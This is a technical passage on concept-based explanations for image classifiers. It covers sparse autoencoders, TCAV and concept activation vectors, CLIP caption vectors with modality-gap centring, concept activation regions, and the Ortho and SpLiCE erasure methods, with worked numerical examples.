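A sparse autoencoder extracts concepts on a larger scale. It is a small network, trained separately from the classifier, that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few concept vectors from a long list. In the version that De Santis and colleagues use, the first layer turns an embedding *a* into a list of concept amounts *h*, and the second layer rebuilds the embedding from them:

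*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑᵀ(*a* − *b*) + *b*ₑ)

*â* = *W*ₓᵀ*h* + *b*

The weights *W* and offsets *b* are learned numbers. Each row of *W*ₓ is a concept vector, and the corresponding entry of *h* is the amount of that concept in the image. Training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of *h*).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in *h*, so most of them become zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The TopK variant omits the second term and keeps only the *K* largest entries. The list usually has more concepts than the embedding has numbers, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons.

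*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders all approximate activations using vectors from a learned list. ACE allows one vector per activation, CRAFT allows any non-negative mixture, and a sparse autoencoder allows a mixture of a few vectors, in amounts computed by a trained layer. In tests on four large vision models, sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than the older methods did with equally few concepts. Good reconstruction matters for abductive and contrastive explanations because it leaves little of the evidence outside the list.

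The extracted concepts have no names. Lee and colleagues note that people still have to label them, and that some may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) automates the labelling for CLIP by comparing each concept vector with the embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and choosing the closest. The concept it named "asleep" responded to sleeping animals of various species, even in datasets that were not used to extract it.

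For other networks, De Santis and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activated a concept and ten that did not, and asked for a short description. They highlighted the relevant region in each image, which sometimes misled GPT-4.1. Some concepts for skin lesions received names about skin tone, probably because the highlighting had changed the appearance of the skin. De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis, so they had GPT-4.1 check for the named concept in up to 1,000 images and trained a new detector on its answers. Naming cost about $0.02 per concept and checking $0.14. There were 278 concepts for bird photographs and 2,648 for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures.

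### Whether the same concepts come back

If a sparse autoencoder supplies the concept set, someone who repeats the training should get roughly the same set. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing the concept vectors *d* from one run with the vectors *d*′ from another, in the way that makes the pairs most similar:

stability = the highest possible average of cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*′ᵢ) over all pairings.

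When TopK autoencoders were trained on the vision encoder DINOv2 in runs that differed only in their random starting point, the average cosine similarity between matched concepts was about 0.5. This has been interpreted, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the concepts come back and the other half are new. The same average could also mean that every concept comes back at an angle of 60 degrees, which would be no better for someone who wants to erase a concept. Older factorisation methods were more stable. In one example, the closest match in the other run to the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

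Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy called the archetypal autoencoder, which requires every concept vector to be, or stay close to, a weighted average of real activations. Its stability matched that of the older methods. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that this comparison was unfair because all the archetypal runs had started from the same concept vectors, so they agreed perfectly before training began, while the ordinary autoencoders had started from different random ones.

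Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on Pythia-160m, a small language model, with random starting points for both methods. After 50 million tokens of training, the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between a concept and its nearest match in the other run was about 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders and 0.35 for archetypal ones. They also found that group averages of activations from the vision model DINOv2, which serve as the archetypal starting points, had an average cosine of 0.298 with each other. This fell to almost exactly zero once the overall average was subtracted from the activations. Without that correction, the distance measure makes any method whose vectors stay near the overall average look more stable than it is.

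The evidence that ordinary autoencoders are unstable in vision is therefore stronger than the evidence that the proposed remedy works. A sensible precaution is to train several times from different starting points and keep only the concepts that recur. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even when the concept vectors roughly agree between runs, the amount of each concept assigned to an image often differs. This matters less if one measures a concept's strength directly as the cosine between the image's embedding and the concept's vector.

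### From 13,000 words to 150

Canizales and colleagues start from common words and narrow them down in stages:

1. Take the roughly 13,000 most frequent words in the captions of MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with descriptions.
2. Keep only words that also appear in CoreWordNet, a dictionary of words with well-defined meanings. This removes "the", "in" and the like.
3. Compare the CLIP embeddings of all remaining words. If two have a cosine above 0.9, drop the less frequent one.
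4. Drop words that are too similar to the classes, since "ship" would be a useless explanation for "ship".
5. Rank the remaining 1,500 words by their mean absolute strength over the dataset, and keep the first *n*.

The ranking uses absolute strength because a strongly negative concept can matter as much as a positive one. The ranking depends on the model, so different networks get different lists. The final sets had 150 concepts for CLIP, 300 for ResNet18 and 200 for VGG19. The fourth step is only partly effective. For ResNet18, {taxi} was one of the most frequent explanations of correctly labelled cars, which is nearly circular because a taxi is a car.

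Ranking by an average may also discard the rare shortcut that someone debugging the model is looking for, because a concept that decides the class in 1% of the images and is almost absent from the rest will rank low. Computing the average only over the images under study would reduce this risk. Canizales and colleagues point out that users can add specialist terms or restrict the list to visible properties.

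To choose *n*, they define a size test. Erase every concept on the list from an image's embedding and run the head. The score α is the share of images whose prediction changes:

α = (number of images whose class changes when every concept is erased) / (number of images).

If removing every listed concept from an image changes the predicted class, the image has at least one abductive and one contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the evidence for the class lies outside the list. A longer list tends to raise the score but makes the search slower.

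They ran the test on RIVAL10, a dataset of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with three erasure methods, LEACE, SpLiCE and Ortho. For CLIP, 150 concepts ranked by strength were enough to score at least 0.75 with all three methods. When they ranked the words by frequency in captions instead, 150 concepts scored below 0.375 with two of the methods, and it took 650 to reach 0.75.

### Why a high score does not validate the concepts

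The size test depends only on the concept vectors, so replacing every word on the list with a random string while keeping the vectors would not change the score. When Ortho erases all the concepts, it removes the part of the embedding that can be written as a combination of their vectors. Replacing the vectors for "sea" and "boat" with their sum and difference would therefore leave the same remainder, although neither new vector stands for anything a person would name.

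Erasing enough arbitrary directions will also remove all the information the classifier uses. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions here, so erasing 150 random directions removes on average 150/512, or 29%, of an embedding's squared length, and erasing 300 removes 59%. Erasing 512 independent directions leaves nothing, and the classifier then gives the same answer for every image. With ten equally common classes, this changes the prediction for about 90% of images, whatever the directions represent. A list of 650 words has more directions than the space has dimensions, so we would learn little about the words from a high score for such a list.

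The score also depends on the erasure method. With the same 50 concepts, LEACE scored 0.875, while Ortho and SpLiCE scored below 0.5. SpLiCE first rebuilds each image's embedding as a weighted sum of concept vectors, so erasing all the concepts always leaves zero, however few there are. Canizales and colleagues do not count images whose class changes during the rebuilding. The SpLiCE score therefore mainly reflects how often the concepts can rebuild an embedding well enough to preserve its class, while Ortho measures a different property.

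Comparing the two rankings is a partial control, since it shows that not every set of 150 words works. But ranking by strength selects the vectors along which the embeddings extend furthest, so erasing them necessarily removes more of the embedding. A better control would erase random directions, or unrelated words, that remove the same share of the embedding's length. If erasing the chosen concepts changed many more predictions than this control did, the score would be evidence that the concepts themselves matter.

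### What happened when researchers used random words

Researchers have run controls of this kind on concept bottleneck models, networks that first compute a score for each concept and then predict the class from those scores alone. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) describes a test on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, using random "attributes" of one to five words each. The model classified birds as accurately with 512 random attributes as with 512 written by GPT-3, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it used only 64 random ones.

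In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) obtained more than 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday pictures using terms from Roman law as the concepts, and again using random strings of letters. This is possible because both layers of the model are linear. If *z* is the embedding, the concept scores are *W*₁*z* and the class scores are *W*₂*W*₁*z*, which is a single linear function of *z*. The second layer can therefore undo the first and classify from the embedding as if the concepts were not there. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear function to the concept layer, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

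De Santis and colleagues cite evidence that random words can match meaningful ones once there are about half as many concepts as dimensions in the embedding. On CUB, they limited how many concepts could contribute substantially to a prediction. Concepts extracted from the network beat random words when about three to five could contribute, but the two performed similarly with ten or more.

These results do not carry over directly to the explanations of Canizales and colleagues, because a bottleneck model trains a new final layer, which can adapt to whatever concepts it receives, while the head of an existing classifier is fixed. But the geometry is similar. A few hundred arbitrary directions can preserve most of what a classifier needs, so erasing a few hundred can plausibly remove most of it. In both cases, a short list of concepts is a more demanding test than a long one.

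Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a list of concepts before using it. For each image, they compute its similarity to every concept, standardise the values, keep the 100 highest and convert them into proportions *p*ⱼ that add up to 1. The measure is the entropy of these proportions, −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ, which is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 fit equally well. On the everyday pictures, concepts written by GPT-3 scored 3.66, Roman law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57.

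For CUB, the differences were much smaller. Human-annotated bird attributes scored 4.31 and the Roman law list scored 4.49, so the measure separates good lists from bad ones less clearly when all the images are alike. The scores also depend on the vision-language model that computes the similarities, and Tapli and colleagues warn against using one threshold for all such models. Because the measure only checks whether concepts fit the images, it makes sense to also use the size test, which checks whether erasing them affects the model.

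### Concepts that networks and people can recognise

A network may barely detect even a relevant concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise concepts from the features of a ResNet18, then compared their performance with that of classifiers for the classes those concepts were meant to explain. They used average precision, adjusted for how rare each concept or class is, with 100% as a perfect score. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3%) by five concepts that were all harder to recognise: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

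Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, because a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by its screen door if it can hardly recognise screen doors. This rule is probably too strict, because a network can combine many weak signals into a reliable answer, so a class may be easier to recognise than any single concept behind it. But a very low score for recognising a concept is still a good reason to doubt that the concept's vector represents what its name suggests.

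Extracting concepts from the network should help, since the network has learned something along the corresponding directions. On bird photographs, detectors for the concepts that De Santis and colleagues extracted had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for a rival method that used a language model's list. Some of this gap may arise because the two methods used different models to label the concepts in each picture.

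Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle. They asked 125 online participants to mark which concepts from a list appeared in a picture and then to guess which of four classes the model had predicted. The explanation was a weighted sum of the concepts.

| Concepts in the explanation | Present concepts that participants found | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's class |
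|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

Participants who saw only example images of each class guessed correctly 60.0% of the time and took 11.6 seconds, so the concepts offered little advantage. When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using no more than 32 concepts. But most participants knew little about machine learning, and an engineer debugging a model might accept a longer explanation.

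This limit applies to the concepts in one explanation, not to the list a program selects them from, so a set of 150 or 300 concepts is not a problem as long as the resulting explanations are short. Canizales and colleagues cite the study and report that most of their explanations, weighted by the number of images each covers, contain eight concepts or fewer.

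## Finding concepts inside the network

A word on the list, such as "sea" or "wheels", can be used in an explanation only once it has a concept vector. There are two common ways to get one. The older way is to collect pictures that show the concept and find the direction that separates them from other pictures. The newer way is to write captions that name the concept and use CLIP's text encoder to turn them into a vector.

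### Vectors from example pictures

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. To find one for "striped":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. This places a flat boundary between them.
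4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

The layer can be the one that produces the embedding or an earlier one. The network doesn't have to have been trained on the pictures or to have learned a class called "striped". A few pictures can be enough. Using 30 per concept from an image search, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

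A simpler version skips the classifier and subtracts one average from another:

*v* = (mean activation of the concept pictures) − (mean activation of the other pictures).

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), subtracting the second from the first gives the vector (2, 0). Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite measurements in which this method ran about 46 times faster than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that two recent methods, PatternCAV and FastCAV, give exactly this direction when the two sets are the same size. The method therefore tends to matter less than which pictures are used.

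A quick way to inspect a vector is to sort unrelated pictures by their cosine similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably represented suits and ties.

### What a TCAV score measures

With such a vector, one can define exactly the sensitivity that TCAV (short for "testing with CAVs") measures. Let *z* be the activation of picture *x* and *h*ₖ(*z*) the score for class *k*. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

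*S*(*x*) = lim ( *h*ₖ(*z* + ε*v*) − *h*ₖ(*z*) ) / ε = ∇*h*ₖ(*z*) · *v*, as ε goes to 0,

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which it is positive:

TCAV = (number of pictures of class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of pictures of class *k*).

A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score in 90% of zebra pictures. Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

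The researchers also tested TCAV on networks where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at heat maps for two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

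TCAV can reveal which of two concepts a network relies on more. The formula also shows why it can't establish that a concept was sufficient or necessary. Suppose the head computes a weighted sum, *h*ₖ(*z*) = *w*ₖ · *z*. The gradient is then *w*ₖ for every picture, so the sensitivity is always *w*ₖ · *v*. For example, a picture of a ship in dry dock has the same sensitivity to "sea" as a picture of a ship in a storm. The TCAV score at the embedding can therefore only be 0 or 1.

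The formula doesn't account for how much of the "sea" concept is present to erase, or for how far the "ship" score is above the runner-up's. A concept that raised every class's score equally would have positive sensitivity for all of them but never change a prediction. A tiny step along one vector also doesn't test whether a concept is sufficient for the prediction, because it doesn't erase the other concepts.

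### Vectors from captions

Canizales and colleagues get their concept vectors from text. They insert each concept's name into 69 templates, producing captions such as "a blurry photo of a wheel" and "a drawing of the wheel". They embed each caption with CLIP's text encoder and average the embeddings, which should cancel most of what is specific to "blurry" or "drawing".

This average needs a correction, because CLIP puts images and texts in two separate regions of its space, as *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) measured the effect on MSCOCO. The average cosine was about 0.3 between two images or two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models each embedding as the centre of its region plus an offset for the concept, which images and texts share:

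caption of a dog = μ_text + dog

photograph of a dog = μ_image + dog

A made-up example with four numbers shows how the centres distort the cosines. The first two numbers stand for sea and forest, and the centres are (0, 0, 3, 0) for images and (0, 0, 0, 3) for texts. A photograph of the sea is then (1, 0, 3, 0), the caption "sea" is (1, 0, 0, 3) and the caption "forest" is (0, 1, 0, 3). The photograph has a cosine of only 0.1 with "sea", while "sea" and "forest" have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, so erasing one would also remove most of the other. After the centres are subtracted, the photograph has a cosine of 1 with "sea", and "sea" and "forest" have a cosine of 0.

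Canizales and colleagues make the same correction. They subtract the mean text embedding from each concept vector and the dataset's mean image embedding from each image embedding, then scale every result to length 1. They compute the text mean from the full list of caption words that their concepts came from. In the MSCOCO measurements, centring brought all three average cosines to zero.

Because centring puts the origin at the average image, a strength of zero means that an image has as much of the concept as the average image, not that it has none. In a dataset of ships at sea, a typical photograph would have a strength near zero for "sea". The signs in an explanation depend on this average, so it makes sense to recompute the average on a different set of images and see which signs change.

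Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. *Mind the Gap* attributes it to the encoders, whose outputs lie in narrow cones even before training. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found that the image and text centres coincided before training, but that afterwards a linear classifier could separate images from texts perfectly, which suggests that the training objective causes the gap. Centring is a reasonable correction in either case.

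One way to check that centring worked is to measure the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding, as *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) does. This distance is not enough by itself, because in *It's Not a Modality Gap* it grew only slightly while the two groups became perfectly separable. A second check is to train a linear classifier to tell centred images from centred texts. If centring worked, the classifier should do little better than chance.

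If CLIP itself is the classifier, centring its embeddings alters the model being explained. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that centring changed CLIP's accuracy by amounts ranging from −4.2 percentage points on flowers to +4.1 on the satellite images of EuroSAT. With generic captions, the change on EuroSAT was +15.3 points. Because the explanation applies to the centred model, anyone explaining CLIP this way should count how many predictions centring changes.

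### Linking another network to CLIP

A ResNet18 classifier has its own embedding space, in which CLIP's vector for "sea" has no meaning. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) found that a linear map can translate embeddings between quite different networks surprisingly well. Canizales and colleagues learn a matrix *W* and an offset *d* that minimise

(1/|*D*|) · Σ ‖ *W* · encoder(*x*) + *d* − CLIP(*x*) ‖², summed over the training images *x* in *D*,

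where CLIP(*x*) is CLIP's embedding of the same image. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same objective. It requires no labels, because both networks simply process the same pictures. For ResNet18 the map has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 numbers to learn. A second map, learned the same way in the other direction, carries embeddings back so that the head can classify them after an erasure.

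The round trip loses information even when nothing is erased. Canizales and colleagues measured this loss with classifiers trained on labelled pictures of horns and wings. For ResNet18, the "horns" score of a group of pictures fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and the "wings" score rose from 0.11 to 0.18. For VGG19, "horns" fell from 0.99 to 0.44 and "wings" rose from 0.00 to 0.33, so most of the difference between the two scores disappeared.

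They suggest that the cause is the difference in size. VGG19's 4,096-dimensional embeddings are mapped into CLIP's 512-dimensional space, which can preserve at most 512 independent directions. A direct check is to map embeddings to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything, run the head on the result, and count the predictions that change. If many change, later explanations will partly reflect the translation.

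The map can also add concepts that the network does not represent. Suppose nearly every ship in the training images is at sea, and the network detects hulls but not water. The map would learn to predict "sea" from hulls because this reduces the error, and ship embeddings mapped into CLIP's space would have a high strength for "sea". Pictures of ships on land help to detect this. If their "sea" strength after mapping is as high as that of ships on the water, it probably comes from the hull.

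### Choosing between pictures and captions

For a long list of concepts, captions take much less work than labelled pictures. A typical concept in Broden has about 50 example pictures, according to Wenkmann and Garreau, so 300 concepts would need about 15,000 labelled pictures. With captions, 300 concepts need 20,700 short texts, but CLIP can embed these without any labelling, and the same pair of maps works for every concept. Adding a concept means embedding another 69 captions.

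Example pictures are better for concepts that CLIP may not know or that are hard to put into words, such as a particular irregularity in a skin lesion. They also give a vector in the network's own space, so there is no need for translation or for a second model that could introduce errors into the explanation. This matters to an assessor who has to justify every step.

*TextCAVs* (2024) derives concept vectors from text and then measures sensitivity with gradients, as TCAV does. *LG-CAV* (2024) uses CLIP to score a common pool of pictures against a description of the concept, then uses those scores to train a vector in the target network. Both methods avoid the need for labelled pictures of each concept but still depend on a vision-language model. For a long list of concepts, a sensible compromise is to use captions for all of them and collect example pictures for a few important ones, to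 check that the caption-based and picture-based vectors rank pictures similarly.

### Concepts that are not directions

Both routes assume that a single direction can represent the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example where this fails even though the network classifies perfectly. Suppose tigers lie at (1, 1) in the embedding space, zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear head can separate all four classes by using each class's coordinates as its weights. But no straight line puts the striped animals on one side and the plain ones on the other. Both groups average to (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction.

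Their alternative is a concept activation region, which can consist of several separate clusters. It relies on a kernel κ, a function that is large for two embeddings that are close together and small for distant ones. The concept density at *z* is

ρ(*z*) = (average of κ(*z*, *p*) over the concept pictures *p*) − (average of κ(*z*, *q*) over the other pictures *q*).

Where ρ is positive, pictures with the concept are more densely packed than pictures without it. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel to draw the region's boundary. They tested it on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird pictures, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. The classifier recognised concepts in new examples considerably more accurately than a linear classifier did, especially in late layers.

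TCAR replaces the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples whose embeddings lie in the concept's region. TCAR correlated more strongly than TCAV with how often people had marked the concept in each class, with correlations of 1.00 against 0.60 for digits, 0.99 against 0.74 for heartbeats and 0.86 against 0.52 for birds. This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates how often the concept is present, while TCAV measures whether the class score responds to it. TCAR is computed without the head, so a high score shows that the concept can be read from the embeddings but does not show that the network uses it.

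Regions also don't fit easily into abductive and contrastive explanations, because a region has no single direction along which to set the concept's strength to zero. They are still useful for checking whether a single vector describes a concept well. If a kernel classifier recognises the concept much better than a linear one, a single vector describes it poorly, and it may help to split the concept into narrower ones, such as "tiger stripes" and "zebra stripes".

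### Variation between runs

A vector trained on example pictures depends on which random pictures were in the second set. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a TCAV score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would lead to opposite conclusions. To measure the effect on the vector itself, they trained 50 vectors for the same concept, each with a fresh sample of *N* random examples, and added up the variances of the vector's entries. They repeated this for values of *N* from 10 to 300, and the total fell roughly as 1/*N*, as their theory predicted, in networks for images, tables and text and in models that combine images and text.

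The variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as *N* grew. The score depends on the sign of each picture's sensitivity, and a sensitivity close to zero can change sign however precise the vector is. Averaging the score over *s* independent runs does reduce its variance, in proportion to 1/*s*. With 2,000 random pictures, it is therefore better to use them all in one run to get a stable vector, but to divide them among many runs to get a stable TCAV score. Erasure depends on the vector, so a single run is better for abductive and contrastive explanations.

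More random pictures cannot make up for too few concept pictures. For the difference of averages, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the vector as

Cov(*v*) = Σ₁/*n*₁ + Σ₂/*n*₂,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of non-concept and concept pictures, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of their activations. If both groups are equally spread out, 50 pictures of each give 0.04 Σ. Raising the random pictures to 5,000 only halves this, to 0.0202 Σ. Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept pictures fixed, so their 1/*N* leaves out this part of the uncertainty. A fuller check is to train the vector about ten times, redrawing both sets each time, and compute the average cosine between the results.

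Caption vectors depend on the templates and on the images used to fit the map, but not on random pictures. Using half the templates, or refitting the map on different images, shows how much the vectors change.

### The choice of non-concept pictures

The non-concept pictures affect the vector's direction as well as its noise. The vector is roughly the average activation for the concept pictures minus the average for the non-concept pictures, so anyone who could set the second average freely could make the vector point in any direction. Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated the danger with an attack on a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs. For each of three classes, they chose a sign for the sensitivities and optimised the vector to give as many of them as possible that sign. Different choices shifted the sensitivities and therefore the TCAV scores. The attack works on activations inside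 the network, so it is a worst case and does not show that a plausible collection of photographs could do the same.

The choice of comparison pictures can also cause problems. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and looked for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison set was random skin pictures, and 60–75% accurate when it was pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. But with the labelled pictures, vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with those for every other concept.

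Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two vectors shared a second set, and they conclude that neither version could support meaningful TCAV scores. A simpler explanation may be that the second set has no vascular structures, so both vectors partly mean "vascular structures are present". Isolating regularity would require a vector trained on regular structures against irregular ones, which Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV. An explanation should state what the second set contained, and a practitioner should rebuild the vectors with a different one. If the cosine between the old and new vectors is low, the concept's name describes the vector only in contrast to a particular set of pictures.

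### Disagreement between layers

Vectors for the same concept from different layers can give contradictory results. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two such vectors can have the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly added to a function that is periodic in the direction of the earlier layer's vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. In a ResNet-50, even a vector for "striped" that was optimised to match the one from an earlier layer had a different effect.

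To see how often this changes the conclusion, they computed a consistency score for each pair of concept and class:

consistency = | 2 · (share of layers whose TCAV score is above chance − 0.5) |.

The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 0.841 for networks trained on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. Even splits were rare (2.1% and 5.5%), but 14% and 23% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In the melanoma network, "ruler" seemed to favour the malignant class at one layer and count against it at another, although the two layers' vectors detected rulers almost equally well.

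For a TCAV score, the remedy is to test several layers and report any disagreement. An explanation based on erasure partly avoids the problem because it only has to describe the embedding that the head receives. But the concept vectors must come from the layer that produces this embedding, since a vector that works well earlier in the network may not be valid there.

### Entangled concepts

If two concepts usually appear together, their vectors may point in similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and was slightly positive in the second. In the third,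 it was almost as high as the cosine between two vectors for the same concept.

This affected the explanations. For the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour, "red" had a high TCAV score in the second version. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably did not use red. This accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network could recognise triangles of every colour and still use red as an additional cue. Striped red squares, which never occurred in training, would be a better test.

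Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts had negative cosines, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". Moving an embedding against "red" would therefore add some blue. Printing the cosines between all pairs of concept vectors before computing explanations helps reveal pairs that are more similar, or more opposed, than their meanings suggest. If the vectors for "sea" and "ship" are nearly parallel, no explanation can attribute a prediction to one concept without the other.

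### Position in the image

A vector can also encode where the concept appears. In many layers of a convolutional network, the activations form a grid of *H* × *W* positions with *D* numbers at each. Nicolson and colleagues arrange the vector in the same grid and compute its length at each position. These lengths, which they call spatial norms, show which parts of the picture the vector responds to. When all the example pictures had stripes on the left, the norms were concentrated on the left.

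For a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for the right often did no better than chance. The separate vectors showed that the network really did depend on position. In the melanoma network, the vector for "dark borders" responded mainly to the top of the picture, but this was probably an accident of the example pictures. Randomly flipping them made the concept classifier more accurate, though the map of the vector's responses changed little.

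ResNet18 averages over all positions before it produces its 512 numbers, so they can't be drawn as a grid. One can instead mirror or shift a picture and measure the concept's strength again. If the strength of "wheels" drops sharply when the car moves to the other side of the frame, the vector needs examples from more positions.

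## Erasing a concept from an embedding

To test whether a prediction depended on "sea", one has to remove "sea" from the embedding and run the head again. Ideally, this would set the strength of "sea" to zero and leave every other concept unchanged. But concept vectors overlap, so lowering the strength of "sea" usually lowers the strength of "beach" too. Canizales and colleagues compare three erasure methods, Ortho, SpLiCE and LEACE, that handle the overlap differently. All three work in CLIP's space, so an embedding from ResNet18 or VGG19 goes through the linear map to CLIP before erasure and through the map back afterwards.

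### Ortho

The simplest way to erase a concept is plain projection. For a concept vector *c* of length 1, it subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along *c*:

*r* = *z* − (*c* · *z*) *c*.

This makes the dot product with *c* zero, but it also changes the dot product with every vector that overlaps *c*. Ortho, which Canizales and colleagues introduced, prevents these side effects. It looks for an embedding *r* whose dot product is zero with each erased concept and unchanged with each kept one. If several embeddings qualify, it takes the one closest to *z*:

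*r* = *z* − *CG*⁺(*C*ᵀ*z* − *t*), where *G* = *C*ᵀ*C*.

The columns of *C* are the concept vectors, so *C*ᵀ*z* lists their current dot products with *z*. The target *t* is the same list with zeros for the erased concepts. *G* contains the dot products between the concept vectors, and *G*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse if no concept vector is a linear combination of the others.

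If the concept vectors are *c*₁ = (1, 0) and *c*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding is *z* = (1, 1), the dot products with *z* are 1 and 1.4. To erase *c*₁, the first number of the edited embedding *r* must be 0. To keep *c*₂, 0.8 times the second number must equal 1.4, so *r* = (0, 1.75).

| Method | Embedding | Dot product with *c*₁ | Dot product with *c*₂ | Cosine with *c*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
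| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| Plain projection | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Ortho | (0, 1.75) | 0 | 1.4 | 0.80 |

Ortho preserves the dot product with *c*₂, but the cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.80 because the embedding becomes longer. Because Canizales and colleagues define strength as the cosine, Ortho preserves the strength of *c*₂ no better than plain projection does here. The embeddings from the two methods also point in the same direction, so a head that compares only directions, as CLIP does when it classifies by itself, would return the same class for both.

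The cosine changes less when much of the embedding lies outside the span of the concept vectors. If all three vectors had a third number, 2 for *z* and 0 for the concepts, the cosine with *c*₂ would fall only from 0.57 to 0.53. Shrinking the third number to 1.71 would then restore the cosine exactly, because it returns the embedding to its original length.

Overlapping concepts also make the edit larger. If two concept vectors of length 1 have a cosine of ρ, erasing one and keeping the other moves the embedding by

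|*c*₁ · *z*| / √(1 − ρ²).

In the example, the cosine ρ is 0.6 and the embedding moves by 1.25, compared with 1 for plain projection. It would move by 2.3 if ρ were 0.9, and by 7.1 if ρ were 0.99. These larger shifts are a good reason to drop near-synonyms from the concept set before erasing anything.

Ortho can even fail to erase the concept. If the list also includes *c*₃ = (0, 1), no embedding can have a dot product of 0 with *c*₁, 1.4 with *c*₂ and 1 with *c*₃. The formula then returns a compromise, (0.18, 1.24), which still has a dot product of 0.18 with *c*₁. In CLIP's 512 dimensions, an exact solution normally exists for a few hundred concepts, but generally not for more than 512.

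### SpLiCE

SpLiCE rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors and then leaves out the erased ones. It chooses weights *w*, none of them negative, to minimise

‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + 2λ · (sum of the weights).

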